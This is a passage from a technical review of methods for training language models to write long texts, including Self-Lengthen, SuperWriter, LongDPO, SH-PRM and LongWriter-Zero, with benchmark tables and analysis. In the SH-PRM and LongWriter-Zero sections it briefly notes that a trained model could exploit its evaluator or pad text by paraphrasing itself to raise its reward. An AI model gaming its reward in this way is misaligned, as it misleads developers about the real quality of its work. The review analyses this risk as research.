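The Extender expands an answer in two steps, because expanding it all at once would run into the usual length limit. It first expands only the first half, to roughly the length of the original answer. Software removes the last third of this expansion, because it might contain a premature conclusion. The Extender then receives the full original answer and continues from the cut, using the expanded part as an example of how much detail to add. The result is about twice as long as the original, and the procedure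 can run three times in each round. Afterwards, the team trains the Generator to write the extended answer directly and the Extender to turn the short version into the long one.

Filters remove answers that grew by less than 20%, repeat phrases often, lack final punctuation or slip into another language. A random selection then favours long answers. If r is an answer's length percentile, from 0 for the shortest to 1 for the longest, the chance of discarding it is 2(1 − r)³, capped at 1. This always removes the shortest fifth, and removes an answer of median length 25% of the time. None of these filters checks whether the added sentences are true or useful.

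After three rounds, the average answer had grown from about 1,000 words to about 8,000, and GPT-4o's quality ratings had fallen slightly. The final training set mixes answers from all the rounds, and the original chat model adds a length requirement to each request based on the answer's actual word count. The first draft about Trieste might give the free port one sentence. Two or three rounds later, that sentence could fill a page, and the request would ask for "about 6,000 words" to match the finished text. All the extra history would come from the memory of a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which is prompted to add specific details and could easily invent some of them.

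In Quan and colleagues' example, a story about a boy who finds a magical book grows from 553 words to 1,071. The opening gains subheadings, similes and a remark about his parents' jokes, but hardly any new events. This looks like padding, though one example can't show how common it is.

To compare methods, Quan and colleagues built LonGen, a benchmark with 240 requests for texts of 2,000 to 8,000 words. Its length score differs from LongBench-Write's. If a request asks for about 6,000 words, a response gets full marks for anything from 4,800 to 7,200 words, and zero at 2,400 or 10,800. GPT-4o rates quality. The backtranslation data were 3,000 texts from Suri and 3,000 Chinese texts from the web, and the plan-and-write data came from LongWriter's method with GPT-4o. They added length requirements to both datasets. The table gives the length score and then the quality score.

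| Added training data | Qwen2-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 / 81.7 | 2.4 / 79.4 |
| Backtranslation | 58.3 / 85.7 | 18.5 / 43.0 |
| Plan-and-write | 58.5 / 85.5 | 49.4 / 82.9 |
| Self-Lengthen | 60.5 / 85.8 | 51.6 / 83.4 |

For Qwen, training on a small model's expansions of its own answers worked about as well as training on texts by GPT-4o or by people, at least according to GPT-4o's ratings. All three methods raised the creativity rating by eight or nine points and lowered the clarity rating by about two.

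On Llama, backtranslation led to repetitive text of very low quality. The researchers suggest that Llama may have seen a different share of human writing in pretraining, but they did not test this. The result is also less certain than it looks in the table. Judging by the decimals of the published averages, only 15 or 17 texts were graded for each trained Llama model, far fewer than the 240 requests.

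The success on Qwen helps explain why backtranslation failed in LongWriter's experiment. Quan and colleagues report much worse results with the original Suri and LongWriter datasets, which lacked suitable length requirements, although they publish no figures for this. Chen and colleagues got gains from examples with accurate stated lengths. Together, these results suggest that the instructions were a bigger problem than the human prose.

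### SuperWriter: plans, drafts and revisions

A finished article rarely shows the planning and revision that went into it. *SuperWriter* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses GPT-4o to generate the planning and revision along with the text, for 4,000 requests from public chat logs. GPT-4o first plays several commentators and a writer, who discuss the task and agree on an outline with word counts. For each paragraph, it writes notes and then the text, with the previous paragraph as context. Finally, it checks every paragraph for contradictions and unclear passages and revises those that need it.

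Some complete records exceeded 100,000 tokens, so the researchers divided each record into three training examples of at most 32,000 tokens, which gave 12,000 examples in all. For the history of Trieste, the first example would go from the request to the outline and include a discussion of whether to proceed by period or by theme. The second would go from the outline to the draft and include a note, before the paragraph on 1719, about why the Habsburgs wanted a port. The third would go from the draft to the final text and might correct a date that conflicts with an earlier paragraph. The trained model, Qwen2.5-7B, performs the same three steps for a new request, and only the final text is used as the answer.

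The researchers also added a round of DPO. For each request, the model wrote five plans, four drafts of each plan and three revisions of each draft, which makes 60 final texts. An LLM judge scored these, and the averages for each plan and draft determined the preference pairs at every stage. (LongDPO and SH-PRM, two later systems, also build preference pairs step by step.)

On WritingBench, a benchmark of 1,200 writing requests, a small critic model scores answers from 1 to 10. The chat model scored 7.43 without further training, a version trained only on SuperWriter's final texts scored 8.21, the three-stage model 8.47 and the version with DPO 8.51. Imitating GPT-4o's finished texts therefore accounted for almost three-quarters of the total gain. Planning and revision added 0.26 points, and some of this may come from the extra computation the model spends on each text.

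SuperWriter also became worse at meeting length requirements. It scored 6.3 on them, compared with 7.5 for the untrained chat model, because it wrote too much when the task was short. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the pipeline, which produces long texts even for small requests. LongWriter-9B had the same problem with open questions in *HelloBench*.

Later evidence for SuperWriter's pipeline itself is mixed. *A Multi-Framework Comparison of Outline Stages in Long-Form Generation with LLMs* (2026) compares seven frameworks, one of which writes without a plan. In one of the study's three writing modes, SuperWriter's pipeline came first on one set of ratings but was 0.23 points behind the framework without a plan on another. The framework without a plan also earned the highest ratings for clarity and coherence on that second set.

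### Which errors the trained model copies

SFT raises the probability of every token in an example answer, including any mistakes. Human-written answers lack the stock phrases of chat models, but their writers often knew things that the instruction leaves out. For example, a historian writing about Trieste may have spent months in the archives. A model trained to reproduce the historian's dates and quotations from a one-page instruction might learn to state such details whether or not it knows them. None of Suri's tests measured this.

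Errors can compound in Self-Lengthen. A false date in a first-round answer becomes part of the training target, and the next Extender may write a paragraph explaining it. The writing can't be much better than what the small model can already produce, because the method uses no outside text to correct it.

SuperWriter's prose has GPT-4o's habits, and GPT-4o also checks it, so the checks may miss the kinds of mistakes GPT-4o tends to make. Dividing the record into stages also makes the unrevised draft the target of the drafting example, so the model learns to write the flaws that the next stage is supposed to remove.

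### Planning only while writing

A pipeline can also plan without any training. *Beyond Outlining* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces WriteHERE, a system that changes its plan as it writes. It treats the request as one large task and splits it into smaller tasks of three types: finding information, reasoning about it and composing text. It keeps splitting these until each is simple enough to carry out.

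The system keeps the tasks in a graph that records which depend on others. At each step, it takes the available task closest to the original request and either performs it or splits it further. When it splits a composing task, the last subtask must also be a composing task, so planning always leads to text. For Trieste, the system might look up the free port, decide how it relates to the city's decline after 1918, write that section and only then plan the next one in detail. If the search turns up something unexpected, the later sections can change. AgentWrite and SuperWriter, by contrast, settle the outline before they write the first paragraph.

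Xiong and colleagues tested WriteHERE on story prompts. Gemini 2.0 Flash compared pairs of stories, and a version of the Bradley-Terry model that allows ties converted its verdicts into scores. With GPT-4o as the writer, WriteHERE scored 2.14, Agents' Room (an earlier pipeline with a fixed plan) 0.87 and a single direct answer 0.27. Making the whole plan in one step reduced WriteHERE's score to 1.10, and removing the task types reduced it to 0.72, below Agents' Room. The task types seem to matter at least as much as the repeated splitting.

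At 2,000 words, WriteHERE and Agents' Room were about equally good on more than half of the prompts, but WriteHERE's advantage grew at 4,000 and 8,000 words. This fits the idea that a fixed outline does more harm in a longer text. But the length test had only 60 prompts, and an LLM judge biased toward more elaborate stories could produce the same pattern. WriteHERE also needs more computation than a direct answer, which the researchers list as a limitation.

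### When to train a pipeline into a model

SuperWriter's pipeline needs 30 to 40 model calls for each text, and the trained model needs three. Building the 4,000 training records therefore took 120,000 to 160,000 calls. The trained model would save that many calls after writing about 4,400 texts. The real break-even point could be later, because training also takes compute and each call to the trained model generates far more text than a pipeline call. It could also be earlier, because the pipeline calls GPT-4o, which is more expensive than a 7-billion-parameter model.

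Training therefore makes most sense for someone who expects thousands of similar requests or has to use a small model. The trained model also keeps the habits of the model that wrote its data. A pipeline's developer can replace GPT-4o with a newer model in an afternoon, whereas updating a trained model takes new data and another training run. A pipeline is also better when the text depends on fresh information, because it can search for the facts about Trieste instead of relying on the model's memory.

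The two approaches can be combined. *Plan Before You Write* presents a planning framework that can run while a model writes or generate examples for SFT. *WebWeaver* (2025) describes a system that writes research reports. Its developers trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 3,300 records of planning and 3,100 of writing. The model learned to operate the pipeline, including its searches, but did not learn to write reports without it.

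### Human prose with reconstructed plans

Several projects from 2026 return to human-written texts and add the plans that those texts lack. Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, began with about 6,000 public-domain books. Language models summarised the scenes, then the chapters and then each book. In training, the model works in the reverse order, going from a prompt through increasingly detailed plans to the original book. The team, from Pageshift Entertainment, reports that its model outperformed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on writing quality, but that consistency over a long text remains difficult. *R2-Write* (2026) instead adds examples of reflection and revision, and its model scored higher than LongWriter and LongWriter-Zero.

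The best-controlled result is from *Unfolding Scientific Papers into Multi-Turn Generation Trajectories for Continued Pre-Training* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took 1.8 million scientific papers, kept the wording of the sections and abstracts, and had a language model add a writing request, an overall plan and notes before each section. This increased the median length from about 11,000 tokens to about 29,000. They then continued pretraining Qwen2.5-7B on 50 billion tokens, including 30 billion from the expanded papers. A control model received 30 billion tokens of the same papers as plain text. Both models then had the same SFT on 20,000 writing examples.

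With GPT-5.5 as the judge, the control averaged 52.1 across four writing benchmarks, while models trained on the expanded papers averaged 53.5 to 54.3, depending on which model had written the plans and notes. Two other LLM judges also scored all of these models above the control, even though they were trained on only about half as much of the papers' original text, because the additions roughly doubled each paper's length. The smallest of the three models that wrote the additions, with 4 billion parameters, produced the best training data, so the method doesn't seem to need a powerful teacher.

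The experiment doesn't prove that the plans made the difference. The additions came from Qwen3.5 models, which are newer than the model being trained, and the control data contained no such text. Some of the gain could therefore come from imitating a newer model, whatever it wrote. Xu and colleagues also ran each setting with only one random seed and had no human readers compare the results.

The gains were largest on academic tasks, where the requested lengths were at most 2,100 words. The reconstructed plans brought no clear gain on LongBench-Write, which is designed for long outputs and includes some requests for more than 10,000 words. The models trained on expanded papers scored 59.3 to 60.4 on it, compared with 59.7 for the control and 60.8 for a model that skipped the continued pretraining.

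## LongDPO and SH-PRM, which reward each part of a text separately

Suppose a model writes a 5,000-word history of Trieste with a lively opening, a fourth section that repeats the second, and an ending that gives the wrong date for the free port. An LLM judge gives the whole text 7 out of 10. Training then reinforces every part of the text, including the mistakes, if the competing drafts scored 6, or discourages every part, including the opening, if they scored 8.

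Credit assignment means working out which of many actions earned a reward. In *Lecture 20*, a set of university slides on reinforcement learning, Grosse and Ba point out that the simplest algorithm raises or lowers the probability of all the actions in a run together, without attempting credit assignment. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) found that, in mathematics, a reward model trained on judgements of separate steps picked better solutions than one trained on final outcomes. LongDPO and SH-PRM apply the same idea to writing, even though a section of a history can be good in many ways and isn't simply right or wrong, as most steps in a calculation are.

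### LongDPO: a preference pair for every section

*LongDPO* (Ping, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of sections instead of pairs of complete texts. It started with LongWriter-8B and a LongWriter model based on Qwen2.5-7B, and took 2,500 instructions from WildChat.

For each instruction, the model writes four candidates for the first section, each up to 2,048 tokens long. A much larger model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, rates them from 1 to 5 on seven principles, including accuracy, logical consistency, variety without repetition and reading experience, under instructions to disregard the requested length. The procedure then picks one candidate, the smaller model writes four continuations of it, and this repeats for up to four levels. The method is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a branching set of choices and gives a bonus to branches it has rarely tried. A complete branch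 has at most 8,192 tokens, or roughly 6,000 words.

The procedure chooses the highest-rated candidate in which it finds no contradiction with earlier sections. The large model extracts factual statements from each chosen section and stores them in a memory, leaving out any that conflict with its own knowledge. Software cuts each new candidate into 128-word pieces and finds those that closely resemble a stored fact, and the large model checks them for contradictions. If the first section dates the free port to 1719 and the highest-rated candidate for the third section gives 1725, the procedure skips that candidate and tries the next best. The chosen candidate becomes the preferred half of a preference pair, and one of the others, picked at random, becomes the rejected half.

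The best of four candidates can still be poor, so when a winner's average rating was 2.5 or lower, the large model compared it with candidates that had scored higher on particular principles and wrote suggestions for improving it. The small model then rewrote the section with up to three of these suggestions in its prompt, and the new version replaced the winner.

The stepwise loss is the ordinary DPO loss with the earlier sections moved into the prompt:

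loss = −log σ( β · log( π(s⁺ | x, s₁, …, sᵢ) / π₀(s⁺ | x, s₁, …, sᵢ) ) − β · log( π(s⁻ | x, s₁, …, sᵢ) / π₀(s⁻ | x, s₁, …, sᵢ) ) )

Here x is the instruction, s₁ to sᵢ are the sections chosen so far, and s⁺ and s⁻ are the preferred and rejected candidates for the next section. The earlier sections are only context, so a weak fourth section no longer affects what the model learns from the first. Both candidates also follow the same text, so they differ in fewer ways than two complete histories of Trieste would.

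### How much the separate pairs contributed

For comparison, Ping and colleagues also trained the same models with ordinary DPO on pairs of complete texts, choosing each pair from four texts per instruction, as in LongWriter's DPO. The table lists the length score and then the quality score on the English half of LongBench-Write.

| Model | 2,000–4,000 words | 4,000–20,000 words | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
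| LongWriter-8B (Llama) | 89.1 / 88.3 | 80.8 / 79.2 | 83.1 / 85.1 |
| … with DPO | 90.0 / 90.5 | 81.1 / 80.9 | 85.6 / 85.7 |
| … with LongDPO | 93.4 / 90.5 | 88.3 / 85.1 | 87.4 / 88.3 |
| LongWriter, Qwen version | 84.2 / 84.8 | 58.7 / 78.1 | 79.5 / 85.1 |
| … with DPO | 89.3 / 84.1 | 60.9 / 78.8 | 81.3 / 85.1 |
| … with LongDPO | 88.6 / 85.6 | 71.1 / 85.4 | 83.5 / 88.5 |

On requests for more than 4,000 words, LongDPO beat ordinary DPO by 7.2 points on length and 4.2 on quality with the Llama model, and by 10.3 and 6.6 with the Qwen model. The Llama model's coherence rating on these requests was 77.1 after ordinary DPO and 85.4 after LongDPO. This difference would be expected if comparing complete texts obscures local faults, but the Qwen model's coherence rating was 83.3 after ordinary DPO, after LongDPO and without any preference training.

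These differences come from very few texts, since only about 12 of the English requests ask for more than 4,000 words, judging by the decimals of the ratings. Two texts rated one point higher on every criterion would therefore account for the Llama model's gain of 4.2 quality points.

The result also depends on the threshold for rewriting weak winners. Ping and colleagues tried 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0, and used 2.5 for their main results. It gave both models their highest quality score on the longest requests. At the other two thresholds, the Llama model's quality scores on these requests were 80.2 and 80.6, slightly below the 80.9 it reached with ordinary DPO. The gain in its length score varied less, and that score was at least 86.2 at every threshold.

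Most of the improvement seems to come from the large model's critiques. When Ping and colleagues trained the Llama model on the section pairs without the critiques, it scored 83.9 for length and 79.5 for quality on the longest requests, compared with 81.1 and 80.9 for ordinary DPO. The Qwen model scored 64.0 and 80.2, compared with 60.9 and 78.8. The small models' own critiques helped less than the large model's. To separate the effect of the critiques from that of training on sections, one would also have to run ordinary DPO on complete texts that the model had rewritten using the same critiques.

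Ordinary DPO did almost as well as LongDPO on LongGenBench, which checks whether a long output contains all the parts that its instructions require. In the 32,000-token version, the Llama model's completion rate was 34.5% before preference training, 65.2% after ordinary DPO and 67.0% after LongDPO. Human annotators rated LongDPO's outputs more consistent than those from the models before preference training in 61.7% of comparisons, and less consistent in 21.6%. They didn't compare LongDPO with ordinary DPO, so their ratings don't show whether training on pairs of individual parts works better than training on pairs of complete texts.

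### SH-PRM: eight candidates after the same earlier text

In *Breaking the Long Horizon*, Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained with GRPO instead of DPO. Their short-horizon process reward method, SH-PRM, gives each paragraph its own reward. These "paragraphs" average 1,480 tokens, or about 1,100 words, so they are closer to sections of a report.

The training set has 1,378 synthetic report outlines on subjects from 80 fields. For each section, the model receives the research question, the outline, the section's title and a reference version of all the earlier sections. It writes eight candidates, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, scores each from 0 to 5 on three criteria:

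- adherence: whether the text keeps to the section's title
- coherence: whether its logic is sound and it follows naturally from the earlier text
- relevance: whether it helps answer the research question

The reward is the average of the three scores, and GRPO's usual formula turns it into an advantage within the group of eight. For example, if a candidate for the second section scores 4.5, 3.0 and 4.5, its reward is 4.0. In a group with a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, its advantage is +1. A candidate for the third section with a reward of 3.0 in a similar group gets −1. Training can then reinforce a good second section and discourage a bad third one, which isn't possible with a single score for the whole report.

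All eight candidates continue the same reference text, so none of them gains from a better beginning. The drawback of using a reference text is that the model never has to continue from its own mistakes during training, as it must when it writes a complete report.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research questions, and gave every model the same source documents. The table shows overall scores out of 100. "Best of eight" means the untrained model wrote eight answers and the evaluator picked one.

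| Method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 29.49 | 35.85 | 26.09 |
| Best of eight | 34.80 | 35.92 | 26.85 |
| GRPO, one score per report | 33.42 | 36.03 | 27.60 |
| GRPO, one overall score per section | 34.55 | 36.48 | 29.55 |
| SH-PRM, three scores per section | 35.61 | 38.84 | 31.16 |

SH-PRM raised Qwen3-32B's score from 35.85 to 38.84, while training with one score per report hardly changed it. But SH-PRM also changes the criteria the evaluator uses. The fourth row separates the two changes by showing the results of training with a single overall score for each section. For Qwen3-32B, rewarding sections separately accounted for only 0.45 of the 2.81 points by which SH-PRM beat the whole-report reward. For the two smaller models, it accounted for about half of the gain. The rest came from the three criteria, and Qwen3-32B's gain seems to depend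 on all of them. Removing any one lowered its score to between 35.0 and 36.4, about the same as with one score per report or no training.

### One evaluator for training and testing

Gemini 2.5 Flash both supplied the training rewards and graded the finished reports, so a model could have scored higher by learning what Gemini rewards without writing any better. Xu and colleagues argue that any bias affects all the methods equally, but a method that is better at raising the reward may also be better at exploiting the evaluator's mistakes.

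As a check, a second evaluator, Qwen-A30B, also graded the Qwen3-8B reports. It ranked the methods in the same order, giving 33.95 to the untrained model, 35.01 to the model trained with one score per report and 36.20 to the one trained with SH-PRM. But SH-PRM's gain over the untrained model was 2.25 points, compared with 6.12 under Gemini, and its lead over the whole-report reward was 1.19 points, compared with 2.19. The evaluators disagreed most on insight, where Gemini's rating rose from 22.73 to 29.56 while Qwen-A30B's stayed at about 31.5. Differences in how they use the scale are unlikely to explain why only Gemini's rating rose. Neither set of scores is adjusted for length, although training on rubrics can make answers longer.

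Three people also ranked the reports for all 100 questions. They preferred SH-PRM to the whole-report reward in 56% of comparisons and to the untrained model in 60%. These win rates imply average ranks of 1.84 for SH-PRM, 2.00 for the whole-report reward and 2.16 for the untrained model, so the human evidence supports a modest advantage at most. The published average ranks are further apart, at 1.84, 2.41 and 2.72, but they average 2.32 when ranks from 1 to 3 must average 2.

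### Ten paragraphs and one reward

Xu and colleagues blame the poor results of whole-report rewards on interference. If a text's reward is the sum of its paragraphs' rewards, the update for paragraph t uses

rₜ + the sum of all the other paragraphs' rewards

and only the first term measures the paragraph itself.

Suppose a text has ten paragraphs whose rewards vary independently from draft to draft, each with a standard deviation of 1. Their variances add, so the total reward has a variance of 10 and a standard deviation of about 3.2. If the fourth paragraph of one draft scores one point above its average, it gets an advantage of 1 when it has its own reward. With a whole-text reward, GRPO divides that extra point by 3.2, so the paragraph adds only about 0.32 to the advantage.

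The other nine paragraphs shift the total up or down with a standard deviation of 3. If the rewards follow a normal distribution, the total is below average in 37% of drafts with a good fourth paragraph, and training then makes that paragraph less probable. This would happen 16% of the time in a text with two paragraphs and about 44% of the time in one with 40. Using the average reward instead of the sum wouldn't help, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation either way.

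Over many drafts these errors cancel out, but the ten-paragraph text needs roughly ten times as many drafts for the same precision. This agrees with *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025), which proves that, under standard assumptions about the data, learning from final outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from separate steps, apart from a factor that grows polynomially with the number of steps. That factor can still add a lot of computation when every draft has 5,000 words.

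Paragraph rewards are probably correlated, since some drafts are better throughout. This makes the total reward a better guide to the quality of each paragraph. If all ten rewards always rose and fell together, the total would be exactly ten times the fourth paragraph's reward, and both methods would give it the same advantage. With a correlation of 0.3 between every two paragraphs, the chance of pushing the good paragraph in the wrong direction falls from 37% to about 22%. Xu and colleagues treat correlation as the worse case because the variance of the total can then grow with the square of the number of paragraphs, to 100 in the example, but much of that variance is useful information.

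Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed in *SD-GRPO* that, in general, the mean squared difference between a segment's own advantage and the whole-text advantage is 2(1 − κ), where κ is the correlation between the two. In the example with independent paragraphs, κ is 0.32, so the difference is about 1.4. The difference is zero when all the paragraphs rise and fall together.

### The control for variance

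Xu and colleagues trained another version of Qwen3-8B to test whether SH-PRM does better only because it reduces noise. Gemini scored each section on the three criteria, as in SH-PRM, but they calculated every section's advantage from the report's total and used more candidates to reduce the noise. This version scored 34.16, compared with 33.42 for the model trained with one score per report and 35.61 for SH-PRM.

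The control is useful because it keeps the criteria the same. On this model, separate advantages seem to add about 1.45 points, even compared with a method that uses more samples. Xu and colleagues go further and conclude that variance can't explain the remaining gap, because the other sections' rewards stay in the update however many candidates the model writes.

That conclusion doesn't follow. Rewards that a section cannot influence have no effect on its update on average, and more samples bring the update closer to that average. OpenAI's *Extra Material*, part of an online course, proves this for rewards that came before an action. The control may have had too few samples to remove the noise. Only a section's real effect on later sections doesn't average out, and the section should get credit for that effect.

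### When one paragraph prepares another

Suppose the model is choosing between two versions of the second section of its history of Trieste. Version A covers only the founding of the free port. Version B also explains the trading privileges that the port depended on, which looks like a digression at that point. The evaluator gives A 4.0 and B 3.5. The eighth section, on the city's decline after 1918, scores 4.5 after B because the model can build on the earlier explanation. It scores 3.0 after A because the model has to explain everything there in a hurry. The two sections together earn 8.0 with B and 7.0 with A, but a separate reward for the second section favours A.

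SH-PRM doesn't reward the preparation later either, because all eight candidates for the eighth section follow the same earlier text. If that text contains the explanation, their scores and the group's average rise together, so their advantages stay the same.

Xu and colleagues reply that the coherence score makes the local reward account for links between sections. It can account for links to earlier text, but not to later text, which the evaluator hasn't seen. LongDPO has the same limitation, because its ratings and its memory of facts are also used to compare a candidate only with earlier text. This matters especially in fiction. *Codified Foreshadowing-Payoff Text Generation* (2026) reports that language models often fail to resolve what they set up earlier in a story, even when the story seems coherent from one sentence to the next.

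A standard compromise is to reward each paragraph for itself and everything after it. As Grosse and Ba explain, an action can't influence past rewards, so leaving them out introduces no bias. In a ten-paragraph text, this cuts the average number of other rewards in a paragraph's update from 9 to 4.5. Giving later rewards less weight reduces the noise further but, as *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) explains, introduces bias. SH-PRM gives them no weight. Xu and colleagues compared this with using the total of all rewards, but not with rewarding each section for itself and later sections.

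Another option is to judge a section by the finished texts it leads to. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie proved that the ideal reward for a step can be an advantage function, which measures how much the step improves the expected final result. SuperWriter's round of DPO came close to this, but it needed 60 final texts for every request.

SH-PRM's results suggest that smaller segments help only up to a point. With Qwen3-8B, dividing reports into two, four and six segments gave overall scores of 34.26, 35.64 and 36.95. With eight and ten segments, the scores fell to 33.20 and 33.58, about the same as with a single reward for the whole report. If the other segments' rewards were only noise, a finer division should not have lowered the scores so much. Short segments may depend more on their neighbours, or they may be harder to judge alone.

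Kim and colleagues tested the effect of dependence between parts more directly, using image captions. When a model described several unrelated pictures, separate rewards worked better than a shared one, and the advantage was roughly twice as large with seven pictures as with three. When it captioned the parts of a scientific figure, which share a context, an equal mixture of separate and shared rewards worked best. With GPT-4o as the judge, captions from the mixture won against those from separate rewards alone by 11.2 and 17.5 percentage points for two model sizes.

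The evidence from prose is less clear. In *Internalizing Academic Writing Workflows for Introduction Generation via Struct-Aware Policy Learning*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2026) trained models to write introductions of about 570 words for scientific papers. They gave separate rewards a weight of 0.7 and a whole-text reward a weight of 0.3. Qwen3-8B had a combined score of 84.7 with both, 83.9 without the whole-text reward and 80.6 without the separate ones. But the whole-text reward helped mainly with length and similarity to the original introduction. Without it, an LLM judge's rating of the writing rose from 3.49 to 3.61, and its rating of factual consistency rose from 4.63 to 4.88.

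## LongWriter-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning with a length reward

A model can also learn to write at length without example answers. Yuhao Wu and the four other researchers behind SuperWriter released *LongWriter-Zero* in June 2025 and later presented it in a talk at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. They started from Qwen2.5-32B, a pretrained model with 32 billion parameters and no chat training. They trained it with GRPO, scoring each complete text it wrote in three ways. Every token in a text has the same advantage, as in ordinary GRPO but not in SH-PRM.

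The prompts came from WildChat and from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public log of chatbot conversations. A language model selected the requests that called for long answers. Each output could be up to 14,000 tokens long, or roughly 10,000 words. The team set the KL penalty to zero.

The reinforcement learning used no example answers, but people had labelled the preference pairs behind one of the rewards, and the final model was also trained on texts that an earlier version had written. The researchers' description of their method as free of annotated and synthetic data is therefore true only in a narrow sense.

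### Rewards for length, writing and format

For the length reward, a reasoning model called QwQ-32B reads each request and predicts a suitable range of word counts. If the user states a number, the range extends 10% to either side. Otherwise QwQ-32B estimates one, such as 800 to 1,000 words for a high-school essay or 6,000 to 10,000 for an academic paper. For a text of L words and a range from a to b, the reward is:

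if L < a: length reward = L / a

if a ≤ L ≤ b: length reward = 1

if L > b: length reward = (M − L) / (M − b)

M is the length at which the reward falls to zero. For a 3,000-word request, a text of 2,700 to 3,300 words gets a reward of 1, and one of 1,350 words gets 0.5. The researchers don't give a value for M. If it were 12,000, the highest limit that QwQ-32B may predict, a text of 6,000 words would get 0.69, and each word below 2,700 would lower the reward about three times as much as each word above 3,300.

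LongBench-Write's length score is zero for any text shorter than a third of the requested length, but LongWriter-Zero's length reward rises from the first word. A 300-word text gets 0.11 and a 600-word text gets 0.22. A model that starts with very short answers can therefore increase its reward from the beginning by writing longer ones.

The writing reward comes from a reward model that the team built on Qwen2.5-72B and trained on the human-labelled pairs. It is supposed to reflect fluency, coherence and helpfulness, but the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't cover detailed factual accuracy.

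The format reward checks that the output has one planning section followed by one final text, and it penalises passages that overlap in meaning. Without such a penalty, a model could easily increase its length reward by repeating itself. If it wrote 1,350 words and then paraphrased them in another 1,350, its length reward would double from 0.5 to 1.

### How normalising can magnify 27 missing words

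These rewards have different scales. The length reward lies between 0 and 1, but a Bradley-Terry reward model has no fixed range. If the writing scores in a group differed by several points, a plain average would leave length with hardly any influence. The team therefore calculates a separate advantage for each reward and averages the three:

A = ⅓ · (A_length + A_writing + A_format)

The final version of the paper adds a step that first rescales each reward to between −1 and 1. If the rescaling is linear, it doesn't change the advantages, because the advantage formula already subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation.

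The same division can turn a tiny difference in length into a large difference in advantage. Suppose three of four answers to the 3,000-word request are within the range and earn 1, while the fourth has 2,673 words, 27 too few, and earns 0.99. The fourth gets a length advantage of −1.73 and the others get 0.58. The advantages would be the same if the fourth answer had only 300 words.

Now suppose the fourth answer is also the best written, with a writing score of 3 where the others have 2. Its writing advantage is +1.73 and theirs is −0.58, which cancels the length advantages. If all four answers have the same format reward, the model learns nothing from the group, because a shortfall of 27 words has offset a clear difference in quality. In a plain average of the rewards, the fourth answer would have come first by a wide margin.

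The length reward limits this problem by giving the same score to every answer within the range, so when all the answers are in range, none has a length advantage. But when all the answers are much too short, a difference of ten words can still count as much as a difference of hundreds.

Other experiments suggest that the magnification can matter in practice. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that results improve without dividing by the standard deviation when rewards are noisy and close together. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper on recommendation systems, one run with fractional rewards broke down after about 850 steps. A run that used another model and also controlled length trained normally, so the researchers regard the magnification as a worst case. Wu's team did not compare its scheme with any other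 way of combining the rewards.

The closest available comparison is from mathematics, where Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, rewarded models for correct solutions and for staying within 4,000 tokens. They normalised either the sum of the two rewards or each reward separately, with a further normalisation across the batch. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 29.4% accuracy with separate normalisation and 23.1% when the sum was normalised. The model trained with separate normalisation also exceeded the limit less often. Separate normalisation can therefore be worth using despite its weakness.

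With both methods, however, the model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its accuracy at first declined. In a larger model, halving the weight of the length reward had little effect on how often answers exceeded the limit. Giving the length reward only for correct solutions worked better. It raised the larger model's accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, although the share of overlong answers grew from 0.2% to 12.3%. A developer could similarly give the length reward only to texts that reach a minimum writing score, whereas LongWriter-Zero gives it in full to any text of the right length, even a badly written one.

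### Planning and further pretraining

The researchers built Arena-Write, a set of 100 writing requests, to track progress during training. Qwen2.5-72B compares each answer with those of six other models, and the 600 verdicts determine an Elo rating. On the usual Elo scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons, and a 400-point lead means winning about 91%. Only 40 of the requests call for more than 2,000 words, so the rating mostly reflects shorter texts.

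The table also includes scores out of 10 on WritingBench, though the researchers did not publish one for the second row. "Further pretraining" means training on another 30 billion tokens before the reinforcement learning or SFT.

| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | Arena-Write | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 964 | 8.08 |
| Further pretraining, then SFT | 971 | – |
| Reinforcement learning, no planning | 668 | 8.04 |
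| Reinforcement learning with planning | 1,221 | 8.12 |
| Further pretraining, then reinforcement learning with planning | 1,447 | 8.69 |

In the versions with planning, the prompt tells the model to think about structure, style and audience before writing the final text. Judges see only the final text. Early in training, the version with planning but no further pretraining had writing rewards close to zero, because it first had to learn the two-part format. It later overtook the version without planning. The planning sections grew longer during training and then levelled off.

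Planning raised the Arena-Write rating by 553 points, which would mean winning about 96% of direct comparisons, but it added only 0.08 points on WritingBench. The researchers note that WritingBench consists mainly of formal tasks, while real users often ask for stories. This may explain part of the difference, though WritingBench's score for literature and art rose only from 7.6 to 7.8. When LongWriter's team added plans to its SFT examples, the scores also changed little. The evidence for a large effect of planning therefore comes from one benchmark and its judge.

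The further pretraining added 226 points on Arena-Write and 0.57 on WritingBench. Chinese novels made up 40% of the text and English books 30%, and the rest was mostly Chinese non-fiction, web writing and industry reports. One percent, or about 300 million tokens, was plans and texts generated by the earlier version of the model that used planning. The model's rating was already above 1,000 when reinforcement learning began.

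The same pretraining raised the SFT model's rating by only seven points, so the books alone probably don't explain the gain. The samples from the earlier version may account for much of it, because they showed the model the required format and how to plan. SFT on examples without plans would have benefited little from them. Another run with the books alone could separate the two effects.

### Reinforcement learning against imitation

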